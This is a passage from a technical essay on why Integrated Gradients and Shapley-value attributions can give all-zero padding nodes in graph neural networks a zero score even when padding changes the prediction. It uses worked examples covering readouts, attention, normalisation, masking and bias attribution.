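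If one does decide that, the features of the padding nodes are missing from the input, and a score of zero is appropriate. But the nodes themselves are still present in the chemist's input, in the baseline, and at every point in between, all of which have ten nodes. Measuring the effect of their presence would require running the network on the six atoms alone, which IG never does.

The mean in the table shows what this leaves out. The input values are 2, 4 and 0, and the output is 2. The baseline values are all 0, and so is the output. The slope for each node is ⅓, so the scores are ⅔, 1⅓ and 0, which add up to 2 as they should. Without the third node the output would be 3, but the calculation doesn't use that number.

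The same goes for the cakes. If the oven was too hot, both cakes will be burnt, and comparing them won't show it. The oven is rightly given no blame for the difference in saltiness, but that doesn't mean it did nothing.

So the defence justifies the score but not the chemist's conclusion. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes a related distinction between attribution, which splits a prediction into contributions, and a causal effect, which is how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature. It describes confusion between the two as a major source of misinterpretation where the stakes are high. "The padding had no effect" is a claim about an intervention, and for padding the natural intervention is to delete the nodes.

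### Impossibility theorems

Even for features that differ from their baseline, as most do, a zero score is in general no more informative, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. They consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves when one feature moves within a certain distance of its actual value, for instance whether the output stays flat or changes.

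Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a test between two hypotheses, that the output is flat and that it changes, in which the user has only the attribution scores to go on. Someone who tosses a coin will be right half the time in either case, and someone who always answers "flat" will be right every time if the output is flat and never if it changes. For any guess made without information, the two success rates add up to 100%. They prove that the scores of a complete and linear method can't guarantee a better total, however the user interprets them. A method is linear in their sense if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. IG and SHAP are both complete and linear.

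The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain any behaviour the user wants to distinguish inside that range, joined to straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition when the behaviour itself consists of straight-line pieces.

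The proof works by changing the function between the baseline and the range of interest. Suppose the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and a user asks about values from 0.8 to 1.2. Model A always outputs 0. Model B falls in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to −2 at $x = 0.8$, then rises with a slope of 10, reaching 0 at $x = 1$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and at the input, so by completeness $x$ scores zero in both. But if $x$ rises from 1 to 1.1, model A still outputs 0 and model B outputs 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this method can combine any behaviour near the input with any score.

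They regard the assumption about the baseline as mild, because an all-zero baseline is usually far from any input of interest. All-zero padding is an exception, but a simpler argument gives the same result there. When the input and the baseline are both 0, all scores are zero for a model that always outputs 0 and for a model that outputs $x$, although only the second model's output changes with $x$. Any rule for interpreting the scores must give the same answer for both models, so its success rates on the two can't add up to more than 100%.

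A guarantee has to hold for every model, including awkward ones, which is arguably too much to ask, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages. They take the functions $ax^n - x$, which have one feature and are about as simple as curved functions can be, draw $a$ at random from a normal distribution, and explain the input $x = 1$. For a range of baselines, the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope at the input at least a quarter of the time.

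They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted what happened to the output. SHAP and IG performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. IG generally did worse with an all-zero baseline than with one that set each feature to its minimum. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

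The plain gradient is guaranteed to be right only about whether tiny changes to a feature matter, within a small enough range, because that is what a gradient measures. This guarantee also applies to a padding node's features, but not to deleting the node, as the neighbour with a zero gradient shows.

These results don't make every score useless. If the model is linear, for example, users can identify its behaviour exactly from the scores. The theorem limits what users can infer from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. IG satisfies both, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is misleading when it describes the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

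The theorem does not apply to methods that lack those properties. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) presents a method for language models that is neither complete nor linear, because its scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Adding 5 to all of them would change nothing that the method computes. A zero can therefore be uninformative here too, since a component scored on its own stays at the starting value of 0 whatever the model does. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, on rankings. When features are collinear, meaning that some of them largely duplicate others, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

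### Relevant features with a Shapley value of zero

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses logic to reach a similar conclusion about SHAP. In this paper, a set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed.

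One of their examples is a classifier with two features, each 0 or 1:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The output for the input (1, 1) is 3. It is 3 whenever $x_1$ is 1 and never when $x_1$ is 0, so $x_2$ is irrelevant to whether the prediction is 3.

The Shapley values come from average outputs. The average over all four rows is 2.5 when neither feature is known. If $x_1$ is known to be 1, the average is 3. If $x_2$ is known to be 1, it is (4 + 3) / 2 = 3.5. With both known, the output is 3. Learning $x_1$ first therefore raises the average by 0.5, and learning it second lowers it by 0.5, so $x_1$ has a Shapley value of 0 even though it decides the prediction. Learning $x_2$ first raises the average by 1, and learning it second changes nothing, so the irrelevant feature $x_2$ has a value of 0.5, which is the whole difference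 between the output and the overall average.

The example also works if the outputs are amounts instead of class labels, which make little sense to average. The Shapley values are the same, and changing $x_1$ from 1 to 0 still changes the output from 3 to 4.

The zero score depends on the reference. With a single baseline of (0, 0) instead of the averages, $x_1$ would score 1 and $x_2$ would score 2. Huang and Marques-Silva report that misleading scores were even more common in their first experiments with baselines.

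They also examined a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, with nine features and 768 possible patients. For 151 of these patients (19.7%), an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one. In two cases a relevant feature, the type of area where the patient lives, scored exactly zero. These two cases are weaker evidence than the small classifier, because a rash of tiny spots was sufficient for the diagnosis by itself. Changing only the patient's area would therefore have had no effect on the diagnosis, even though the area was relevant in the logical sense.

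Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who advocate Shapley values, wrote in 2010 that any effect of a feature on the output would be reflected in its score. Huang and Marques-Silva quote this claim to answer the objection that relevance and attribution are different ideas and need not agree. The claim is the converse of the dummy property, and the small classifier is a counterexample to it. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) warns that, in practice, people overlook important features because they scored zero.

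*Towards trustable SHAP scores* later tried to repair the method by changing the characteristic function, the rule that determines the model's output when only some of the features are known. It argues that the corrected scores are safe to use. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still describe the usual Shapley values as provably lacking in rigour and survey logic-based alternatives. For padding, a new characteristic function would help only if it deleted nodes, because blanking their features would leave all ten nodes in the chemist's graph.

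## How an all-zero padding node can change the prediction

The chemist's software added four blank nodes to a six-atom molecule. These nodes can change a network's prediction even though every number in them is zero, because the network may turn the zeros into other numbers or count the nodes regardless of what they contain. Whether this happens depends on how the network's layers are built.

### Why graphs get padding

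Graphics processors work fastest on rectangular arrays of numbers. Networks usually process graphs in batches, and a batch fits into one such array only if every graph has the same number of nodes. By default, the function in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.utils._to_dense_batch* adds rows of zeros to each graph to match the largest one in the batch. In its example, three graphs have two, one and three nodes, so the first gets one row of zeros and the second gets two. The function also returns a mask that marks the real rows, but applying it is up to the user.

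The same library can also store a batch without padding, by keeping all the nodes in one long list and using a second list to record which graph each node belongs to. The padded, rectangular format can be faster, though. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) chose it for that reason in *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks*, even though their graphs had few edges.

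Other networks need padding because they have a fixed number of inputs or outputs. In the forum thread *Node regression on graphs with different sizes*, a user has graphs of 299 and 309 nodes and wants one prediction per node. The user makes the sizes match by adding unconnected nodes with all-zero features.

When graphs are padded to the size of the largest graph in the batch, a six-atom molecule gets four padding nodes if the largest molecule has ten atoms, and 24 if the largest has 30. If the network responds to padding, its prediction for a molecule therefore depends on which other molecules are in the batch.

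### Other nodes that can look blank

A padding node represents nothing. Several other kinds of node can look just like it, although their zeros or their presence mean something.

A real node may have measured zeros. In the citation datasets Cora and CiteSeer, each feature records whether a certain word occurs in a paper, so a zero means that the word is absent. About 99% of the entries are zero, according to *Why GNNs Look Robust to Missing Features*, a summary of Ferrini and colleagues' *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (2026).

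A zero in a node's data may instead stand for a missing value, such as the reading of a sensor that was offline. Ferrini and colleagues propose a network called GNNmim, which fills the gaps with zeros and gives each node a second list of numbers marking which values are missing. This list is also called a mask, but the network learns from it, since the fact that a value is missing can be informative, whereas a padding mask is used to keep blank nodes out of the calculation.

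An isolated node is a real node without edges, such as a sodium ion drawn without bonds in a salt. In an adjacency matrix, isolated nodes and padding nodes both appear as a row and a column of zeros. *Generator-based Graph Generation via Heat Diffusion* (2026) describes this kind of padding, but for graphs with disconnected nodes it uses only the largest connected part in training, so this ambiguity doesn't arise.

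Finally, designers sometimes add a virtual node that is meant to change the prediction. It may also start with all-zero features, and they connect it to every other node. *Understanding Virtual Nodes* (Southern, Di Giovanni and colleagues, 2024) explains that this lets any two nodes exchange information in two steps, however far apart they are in the original graph.

The input values alone aren't always enough to distinguish these cases. An isolated node whose features were all measured as zero has the same input as a padding node, so a network without a mask must process the two identically.

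### Zeros that don't stay zero

A typical layer multiplies a node's features by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a bias $b$, and applies ReLU. For an all-zero node, this gives

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W \cdot 0 + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$$

If $b$ is 0.5, every padding node has the value 0.5 after the layer, and the chemist's four padding nodes add 2 to a sum readout. If $b$ is negative, ReLU returns 0 and the nodes stay at 0. Some other activation functions make padding nodes nonzero even without a bias. The sigmoid function, for example, turns 0 into 0.5.

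PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.dense.dense_gcn_conv* shows how this can happen. By default, the layer adds a bias to every row, including the padding rows. The bias starts at zero, so padding nodes stay at zero in an untrained network, but training can make them nonzero. The layer resets the padding rows to zero only if the user supplies the mask. According to the layer's documentation page, PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.nn.dense.DenseGCNConv*, the mask is optional and absent by default.

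A node can also send a non-zero message while its features are still zero. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that take another neural network as input, with its neurons as nodes and its weights as edges. In one design, a message is a learned function of the edge's weight and the sender's features, so it can be non-zero even when those features are all zero. In another, the layer multiplies the sender's features by the edge's weight, so an all-zero node sends a message of zero.

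### Readouts that count or compare nodes

A mean readout responds to padding nodes even if they stay at zero throughout. With $n$ real nodes and $m$ padding nodes, the result is

$$\frac{1}{n+m}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i = \frac{n}{n+m} \times \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the mean of the real nodes. For the chemist's molecule, the fraction in front is 6/10, so padding shrinks the readout to 60% of its proper value. In a batch with a thirty-atom molecule, the readout would shrink to 20%.

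A sum readout avoids this problem as long as the padding nodes stay at zero. Ma and colleagues show that no other readout does among those that add up the nodes' values and multiply the total by a number $c_n$, which depends only on the number of nodes $n$. Adding $m$ blank nodes never changes the result only if $c_{n+m} = c_n$ for every $m$, so $c_n$ must be constant, which makes the readout a sum. But designers sometimes want the result to stay the same when every node is replaced by $k$ copies. This requires $c_{kn} = c_n/k$, which makes the readout a mean. Only $c_n = 0$ meets both conditions, and it always gives an output of zero. Ma and colleagues cared more about copying, so they chose a mean and accepted that padding could change the result.

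A maximum readout isn't of this form. Copying nodes never affects it, and padding affects it only if the padding value is larger than every real value. If the real nodes have the values −3 and −1, the maximum is −1, but a padding node with the value 0 raises it to 0. After a ReLU, no real value is below 0, so a padding node at zero can't raise the maximum. But if a bias has given the padding node the value 0.5, it can still raise the maximum, for example when the real values are 0.2 and 0.4.

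### Attention

Attention sets the weights of its average by computing a score $s_j$ for each node $j$ and applying a softmax:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Many networks compute each score by multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the products. If one list comes from a blank node and contains only zeros, the score is 0. The weight is computed from the exponential of the score, and $e^0 = 1$, so a score of 0 still gives a positive weight.

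Suppose a node attends to a single real neighbour, whose score is 1. The neighbour gets a weight of 1. Adding a padding node with a score of 0 lowers the neighbour's weight to $e/(e + 1)$, or about 0.73, and the padding node gets the remaining 0.27. If the neighbour's value is 10, the weighted average drops from 10 to 7.3. With four padding nodes, the neighbour's weight would be about 0.40. A real neighbour with a negative score loses even more weight. If its score were −2, a single padding node would reduce its weight to only 0.12.

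Some networks restrict attention to nodes that share an edge, so unconnected padding has no effect on the real nodes. In graph transformers, which Southern and colleagues compare with virtual nodes, every node attends to every other node, so padding can affect the real nodes even without edges. Language models, which use attention over words and word fragments, have a similar problem. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) found in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* that even small amounts of unmasked padding changed the models' internal representations, although padding in language models isn't generally all zeros.

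### Normalisation

Many networks rescale their values between layers to keep training stable. They typically subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation, and including padding nodes in the calculation can distort both.

If two real nodes have the values 2 and 4, their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1, so normalisation turns the values into −1 and 1. Including two padding nodes with the value 0 in the calculation changes the mean to 1.5 and the standard deviation to about 1.66. The real values then become 0.30 and 1.51 instead of −1 and 1, and the padding values become −0.90 instead of staying at 0.

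Chen and colleagues observed the likely consequences in a trained network. Their task was Max-Cut, which asks how to divide a graph's nodes into two groups so that the edges between the groups have the largest possible total weight. Because their network stores a value for every pair of nodes, padding takes up a lot of space. A 50-node graph padded to 100 nodes fills only a quarter of its 100 × 100 grid. They compared four versions of the network:

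- SpatialNorm computes the mean and standard deviation over the whole grid, including the padding.
- GraphNorm computes them over the real entries only.
- LayerNorm computes them separately for each entry, over that entry's own features.
- The last version has no normalisation.

With SpatialNorm, the network did badly on graphs with fewer than about 50 nodes and improved as the graphs grew. The other three versions were most accurate on small graphs and got worse with size. All four performed about equally well near 100 nodes, where the graphs had hardly any padding. Since small graphs were the easiest for the other versions, padding explains SpatialNorm's errors better than graph size alone.

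Chen and colleagues describe LayerNorm as completely immune to padding. That is true of the mean and standard deviation, which never mix a real entry with a blank one. But LayerNorm ends by multiplying by a learned number $\gamma$ and adding another, $\beta$. For an all-zero entry, the result is

$$\gamma \times \frac{0 - 0}{\sqrt{0 + \epsilon}} + \beta = \beta$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The padding entry now has the value $\beta$, and a later step that mixes entries can pass it on to the real ones.

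### Edges and degrees

In most cases so far, the padding nodes had no edges. Edges give them another way to affect the real nodes, because many networks scale messages by degree, the number of edges a node has. A graph convolutional network multiplies the message between nodes $i$ and $j$ by $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are their degrees.

Suppose two connected nodes have the values 2 and 4. Each also has a self-loop, an edge to itself, so both have a degree of 2 and every message has a weight of ½. After one round, each node has the value (2 + 4)/2 = 3. If software adds two padding nodes and assumes a complete graph, it may connect every node to every other. All four nodes then have a degree of 4, and every message has a weight of ¼. Each real node ends up with (2 + 4 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1.5, half its value without padding, even though the padding nodes sent only zeros.

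After this round, the padding nodes also have the value 1.5, and in the next round they send it to the real nodes. The padding nodes now act as unintended virtual nodes. Ma and colleagues describe a related case in networks that send messages in both directions along each edge. A blank node may send only zeros forwards, but messages travelling backwards can give it non-zero values.

Self-loops alone are less of a problem. PyTorch Geometric's layer adds a self-loop to every row, including the padding rows, but a padding node with no other edges sends messages only to itself and doesn't change the degrees of the real nodes.

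### Zero as a location

If a node's features are its coordinates, an all-zero padding atom sits at the origin, (0, 0, 0). Programs often centre a molecule on the origin, which puts the padding atom in the middle of the molecule.

An all-zero padding node sits at the origin, which matters when software uses distances to decide which nodes are neighbours. If the software connects atoms less than 1.5 units apart, an atom at (1, 0, 0) gains a false neighbour for every padding node, because it is 1 unit from the origin. If the software instead connects each atom to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, padding nodes can take the place of real atoms. Padding nodes are also zero distance apart, so any formula that divides by the distance between them will fail unless it has a safeguard.

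### Padding as a measure of graph size

If every graph is padded to ten rows, a graph with four padding rows has six real nodes. The amount of padding therefore gives the size of the graph, and a network that responds to padding can learn to use that size.

All-zero padding nodes can change a mean readout because the mean counts them. Suppose that every real node has the value 1 after message passing. Without padding, the mean is 1 for a graph of any size. If the software pads every graph to ten nodes and the padding nodes stay at zero, the mean is 0.6 for a six-atom molecule and 0.9 for a nine-atom one, so the readout now reflects the number of real nodes. If the software pads only to the largest graph in each batch, the mean is a noisier measure of molecule size because the same molecule can get different amounts of padding in different batches.

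Graph size is often useful for prediction. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Graph Classification Datasets in Benchmarks for Assessing GNNs* (2024) reports that the numbers of nodes and edges correlated with the class labels at above 0.2 in most of the datasets it examined, and often above 0.4. Training may therefore reward a network for responding to padding. If toxic molecules in the chemist's data tended to be large, for instance, a network could learn to treat blank nodes as evidence that a molecule is safe. The correlations don't show that any network learned size from padding, however, and a network with a sum readout can learn size without padding.

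### When padding has no effect

Padding has no effect on a prediction if the network applies a correct mask at every step that mixes or counts nodes. If the network masks only some of those steps, padding may still change the prediction.

In this example, PyTorch Geometric's layer has a weight of 1 and a bias of 0.5. The graph has two connected real nodes with the values 2 and 4, and an unconnected padding node with the value 0. As in the earlier calculation, the layer averages the two real values to get 3 for each real node, and adding the bias gives 3.5. The padding node gets 0 + 0.5 = 0.5. The table shows the results of three readouts with and without masks.

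| Readout | No mask | Mask in the layer only | Mask in the layer and the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Mean | 2.5 | 2.33 | 3.5 |
| Maximum | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The last column matches what the network would give without the padding node. Masking the layer is enough for the sum, but it moves the mean further from the correct value. The padding node now contributes nothing to the total, but the readout still divides by three. The correct masked mean is

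$$\frac{\sum_i m_i h_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a real node and 0 for a padding node, so the mask applies to both the total and the count.

To mask a padding node in a maximum or in attention, software replaces the node's value or score with $-\infty$, which can't be the maximum and gives a weight of $e^{-\infty} = 0$. Multiplying by zero isn't reliable in these cases, because zero can be the largest value and a score of zero still gets some weight. Normalisation has to compute its statistics over the real nodes only, and if padding nodes have edges to real ones, the software has to remove those edges before it counts degrees. *Generator-based Graph Generation via Heat Diffusion* instead uses only the part of each weight matrix that corresponds to the graph's actual size.

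A mask can also be applied in the wrong place. The forum user with 299 and 309 nodes reports solving the problem with a mask that selects which values to use for training. This stops the network from learning to predict targets for blank nodes, but it doesn't by itself stop those nodes from affecting the real ones during the calculation. The padding probably did no harm in that case because it had no edges and the network had no readout, but the same mask wouldn't stop padding from changing the output of a network with a mean readout.

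Some networks don't need a mask. *On Transferring Transferability* (2025) analyses Deep Sets, which apply one function to every element of a set, combine the outputs, and apply a second function to the result. Zero padding doesn't change the prediction if the network sums the outputs and the first function maps zero to zero, but it generally does if the network averages them. *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization* (2026) gives the same condition for sum-based rules. A graph network has to meet this condition in every layer, and its padding nodes must not affect the real ones through attention, normalisation or degrees.

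In such a network, an all-zero padding node has no presence influence but may still have feature influence, as in the earlier sum example. A complete mask removes both, because the real nodes and the readout never use the padding node's values.

### An example of careful masking

*PRIM* (Lohse, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with masks at several points. PRIM uses measurements from before and during a fault in a complex system, such as a group of connected online services, to estimate which variable caused it. Each variable is a node, and the larger of the two models has room for 100 nodes.

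PRIM handles padding as follows:

1. It fills the unused positions with zeros and creates a mask that marks them as padding.
2. In the layers where nodes attend to one another, the mask keeps the padding positions from contributing. Other layers compare different measurements of the same node, so they don't mix real nodes with padding.
3. After every LayerNorm, it multiplies the padding positions by zero, which removes the $\beta$ that LayerNorm may have added.
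4. Before it converts the final scores into probabilities, it sets the scores of the padding positions to $-\infty$. It does the same during training.

The last step matters because the conversion uses the same formula as attention. Suppose two of ten positions hold real variables, with scores of 1 and 0, and the other eight are padding. With the mask, the first variable gets a probability of 73%. If the padding positions were included with scores of 0, it would get 23%.

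PRIM needs the attention mask even though the padding measurements are zero. PRIM attaches other numbers to each measurement, including a code for the node's position in the list, so the numbers for a padding position wouldn't all be zero.

Even with these masks, PRIM's calculation depends on the size of the graph. Before padding, PRIM multiplies the real values by $K_{\max}/k$, where $K_{\max}$ is the number of positions and $k$ is the number of real nodes. With 100 positions, it multiplies the values by 5 for a graph with 20 real nodes and by 2 for a graph with 50. Lohse and colleagues do this to keep the values inside the network at a similar scale for graphs of any size. The factor acts directly on the real nodes, so the padding nodes don't cause this effect. But deleting the padding positions and recalculating the factor from the shorter list would change the real values and could change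 the prediction.

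## Where the effect of padding goes in the explanation

Padding can change a prediction, but IG with an all-zero baseline gives every all-zero padding node a score of zero. By completeness, the scores and the baseline output add up to the prediction, so the effect of the padding must be in the real nodes' scores, the baseline output, or both.

### A four-node example

The following example is constructed for illustration and does not come from a trained network. A graph has two real nodes with the features 1 and 2, two padding nodes with the feature 0, and no edges. The network encodes each node separately as

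$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x + 1)$$

and then combines the encoded values in a readout. The real nodes get the values 3 and 5. Each padding node gets the value 1, which comes entirely from the bias.

With a mean readout, the output is (3 + 5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5. Without the padding nodes it would be (3 + 5)/2 = 4. If the network classifies a molecule as toxic when the output is above 3, the padding changes the answer from toxic to safe.

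For the padded graph, the IG baseline sets all four features to zero, so every encoded value is 1 and the output is 1. Between the baseline and the input, $2x + 1$ stays positive, so the ReLU changes nothing and each node has a constant slope of 2/4 = 0.5. The real nodes score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.5 = 1, and each padding node scores 0 × 0.5 = 0. In the graph without padding, the slope is 2/2 = 1, and the real nodes score 1 and 2.

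With a sum readout, the output is 10 with padding and 8 without. Every slope is 2 in both graphs, so the real nodes score 2 and 4 either way. The baseline output is 4 with padding and 2 without, because each blank node adds 1.

| Readout | Graph | Output | Baseline output | Output minus baseline output | Scores of the real nodes | Scores of the padding nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | With padding | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
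| Mean | Without padding | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 and 2 | – |
| Sum | With padding | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 and 4 | 0 and 0 |
| Sum | Without padding | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 and 4 | – |

### Smaller scores or a larger baseline output

Under the mean, the padding lowers the output by 1.5, and the real nodes' total score falls by the same amount, from 3 to 1.5. Someone who sees only the padded explanation will think the real nodes contributed little. No score is negative, so nothing seems to have lowered the output, although the padding brought it below the threshold.

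Under the sum, the padding raises both the output and the baseline output by 2. IG subtracts the baseline output from the output, so the padding's effect cancels and the scores don't change. The effect remains in the baseline output, which IG doesn't attribute to any node.

The same accounting works for any network that can run on both graphs. Let $F_p$ be the network's output with padding and $F_r$ its output on the real nodes alone, and let $S_p$ and $S_r$ be the total scores of the real nodes in the two cases. Completeness gives $F_p(x) = S_p + F_p(x')$, since the padding scores add nothing, and $F_r(x) = S_r + F_r(x')$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

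$$F_p(x) - F_r(x) = (S_p - S_r) + \left(F_p(x') - F_r(x')\right)$$

The effect of the padding equals the change in the real nodes' total score plus the change in the baseline output.

Padding can change the real nodes' scores and the baseline output at the same time. Suppose the software masks the padding nodes in the encoding step, setting their values to 0, but still counts them in the mean. The output is then (3 + 5)/4 = 2 and the baseline output is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. The output is 2 lower than for the unpadded graph because the real nodes' scores fall by 1.5 in total and the baseline output falls by 0.5.

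The two changes can also offset each other, in which case padding changes the explanation but not the prediction. If the software gave each padding node a fixed encoded value of 4, the mean would be 4 with or without padding, but the baseline output would rise from 1 to 2.5 and the real nodes' scores would halve.

The relative sizes of the scores don't show the effect of padding either. In every row of the table, the first real node has one third of the total score and the second has two thirds. A heat map that scales its colours to the largest score would look the same in all four cases.

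### Why the completeness check passes

In each row of the table, the scores add up to the output minus the baseline output, as they should. Since the slopes are constant, even a single integration step gives the exact scores, and software would report zero error.

Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a sanity check that a method's accounting is reasonably comprehensive. Checking completeness can reveal a poor approximation of the integral but not the effect of the padding, because the padding is in both the input and the baseline.

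Their other advice, to check that the baseline output is near zero, is a little more useful. Under the sum, the baseline accounts for 4 of the 10 units of output, which should make a user suspicious. But the baseline output is 2 even without padding, so a large value doesn't show that padding is responsible.

Padding can also have an effect when the baseline output is zero. If the encoding is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$, with no bias, the padding nodes stay at zero and the baseline output is zero under both readouts. The mean is still 1.5 with padding and 3 without.

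This limits what a neutral baseline can guarantee. Matuszek and colleagues justify their all-zero baseline by noting that all their networks predict "no pattern" for it. That is a good reason to choose the baseline, but for a padded graph it would determine only the baseline output in the equation above. The same is true of the network in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, which learned to output 0.5 for a blank molecule. If a network outputs 0.5 for blank graphs of every size, padding can't change its baseline output, so any effect padding has on the prediction must appear in the real nodes' scores.

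### The gradient at a padding node

The padding nodes' scores are zero even though the output's slope with respect to their features is 0.5 under the mean and 2 under the sum, the same as for the real nodes. Raising a padding node's feature from 0 to 0.1 would raise the output by 0.05 under the mean and 0.2 under the sum.

These slopes show feature influence, which IG doesn't show when it multiplies them by a distance of zero. They don't measure presence influence. Under the mean, adding the two padding nodes lowers the output by 1.5, even though the slope is positive. Under the sum, each padding node adds 1 to the output, which comes from the bias, not the slope of 2. If the bias were 3, each padding node would add 3, but the slope would still be 2.

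### Giving credit to the biases

In the sum example, the padding affects the output only through the bias. IG assigns scores only to features, so the bias gets none. Adding 100 to the bias of a network's last layer would raise the output by 100 on both the input and the baseline, so every IG score would stay the same.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, proposed a method that scores biases too. They point out that a linear model with $D$ features has $D + 1$ parameters, one weight per feature and a bias, so a list of $D$ scores can't fully summarise even this simple model. For a ReLU network, they prove that

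$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

where the $b_j$ are the biases. The first sum gives each feature its value times its slope, and the second does the same for each bias. Together they equal the whole output, so the method needs no baseline.

Srinivas and Fleuret developed the method for image networks and call its visual form FullGrad. Such networks apply the same bias at every position, so each position has its own copy of the bias and can have its own score. A graph network that encodes every node in the same way also has one copy per node. In the four-node example, the slope with respect to each copy is ¼ under the mean and 1 under the sum. The table shows each node's credit as a feature part plus a bias part.

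| Readout | First real node | Second real node | Each padding node | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 + 0.25 | 1 + 0.25 | 0 + 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Sum | 2 + 1 | 4 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 10 |

Under the sum, the two padding nodes now get a combined credit of 2, which is how much the output falls when they are deleted. Under the mean, they get a credit of 0.5, although deleting them would raise the output by 1.5. The credit has the wrong sign because the decomposition splits up the padded output and does not account for what the mean would be with fewer nodes. If the encoding had no bias, the padding nodes would get no credit under the mean but would still halve the output.

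Besides explicit biases, Srinivas and Fleuret count implicit ones, such as the running averages that a network stores for batch normalisation, and found that these were often much larger. An activation function can also have an implicit bias. The sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5, and since the feature part is zero there, the whole 0.5 counts as implicit bias.

FullGrad's pictures are less exact than its equation. To make them, Srinivas and Fleuret take absolute values and rescale each map of bias scores to lie between 0 and 1, after which the scores no longer add up to the output. The usual rescaling starts by subtracting the smallest value. In the four-node example, where the bias part is the same for every node, this would turn all four values into zeros. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) adds that the practical version drops the biases of fully connected layers. In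 a graph network, such a layer often follows the readout, and its biases belong to the whole graph rather than to any one node.

### How much biases matter in trained networks

The bias part can account for much of a prediction. Near each input, a ReLU network behaves like a linear model, $wx + b$. The constant $b$ combines the biases of all the layers and varies from input to input, because different inputs switch on different ReLUs. In *Bias Also Matters*, Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019) tested image classifiers using only one part of this model at a time. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the complete network was 90.9% accurate, the $wx$ part alone 71.5%, and $b$ alone 62.2%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 66.8%, 40.3% and 36.5%. On Fashion-MNIST, $b$ alone was only 24.6% accurate.

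These figures don't measure how much of a prediction IG leaves in the baseline output. The bias part and the baseline output generally differ, though they are equal in the four-node example because no ReLU switches on or off between the baseline and the input. For the saturating function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ from earlier, the baseline output is 0 and IG gives the input $x = 2$ a score of 1. Srinivas and Fleuret's method instead gives $x$ a score of 0 and assigns the whole output to a bias.

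Wang and colleagues distribute $b$ among the input features with a method called bias backpropagation. It starts at the output and passes each layer's bias down to that layer's inputs until it reaches the features. The first of their three rules for dividing the bias gives a share only to inputs whose product with their weight isn't zero. If a neuron has one input of 0 and another of 3, with nonzero weights, the second input gets the whole bias. A padding node in the four-node example has no nonzero input to receive its bias, so the rule's formula divides zero by zero. A method that accounts for biases can therefore still fail to credit padding, depending on how it divides them.

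Another approach is to remove the network's biases. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that many common networks without biases scale with their input, meaning $F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x)$ for any $\alpha \geq 0$. With an all-zero baseline, each IG score then equals the feature's value times the output's slope with respect to that feature at the input, so computing the scores takes one gradient calculation instead of dozens.

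Accuracy fell only slightly in Hesse and colleagues' tests on ImageNet. The share of images whose correct label was among the network's top five guesses fell from 79.2% to 78.5% for AlexNet, from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG16, and from 92.6% to 91.1% for ResNet-50. Wang and colleagues found a larger loss of about 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so Hesse and colleagues are right to recommend a preliminary test. They also warn that a network that always outputs zero for a zero input may be unsuitable for some tasks.

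Removing the biases in the four-node example stops padding from affecting the sum, which becomes 6 with or without padding, but padding still affects the mean. The IG scores are the same with and without the biases, so a user can't tell from them which of the two networks responds to padding under the sum.

### Attention and normalisation

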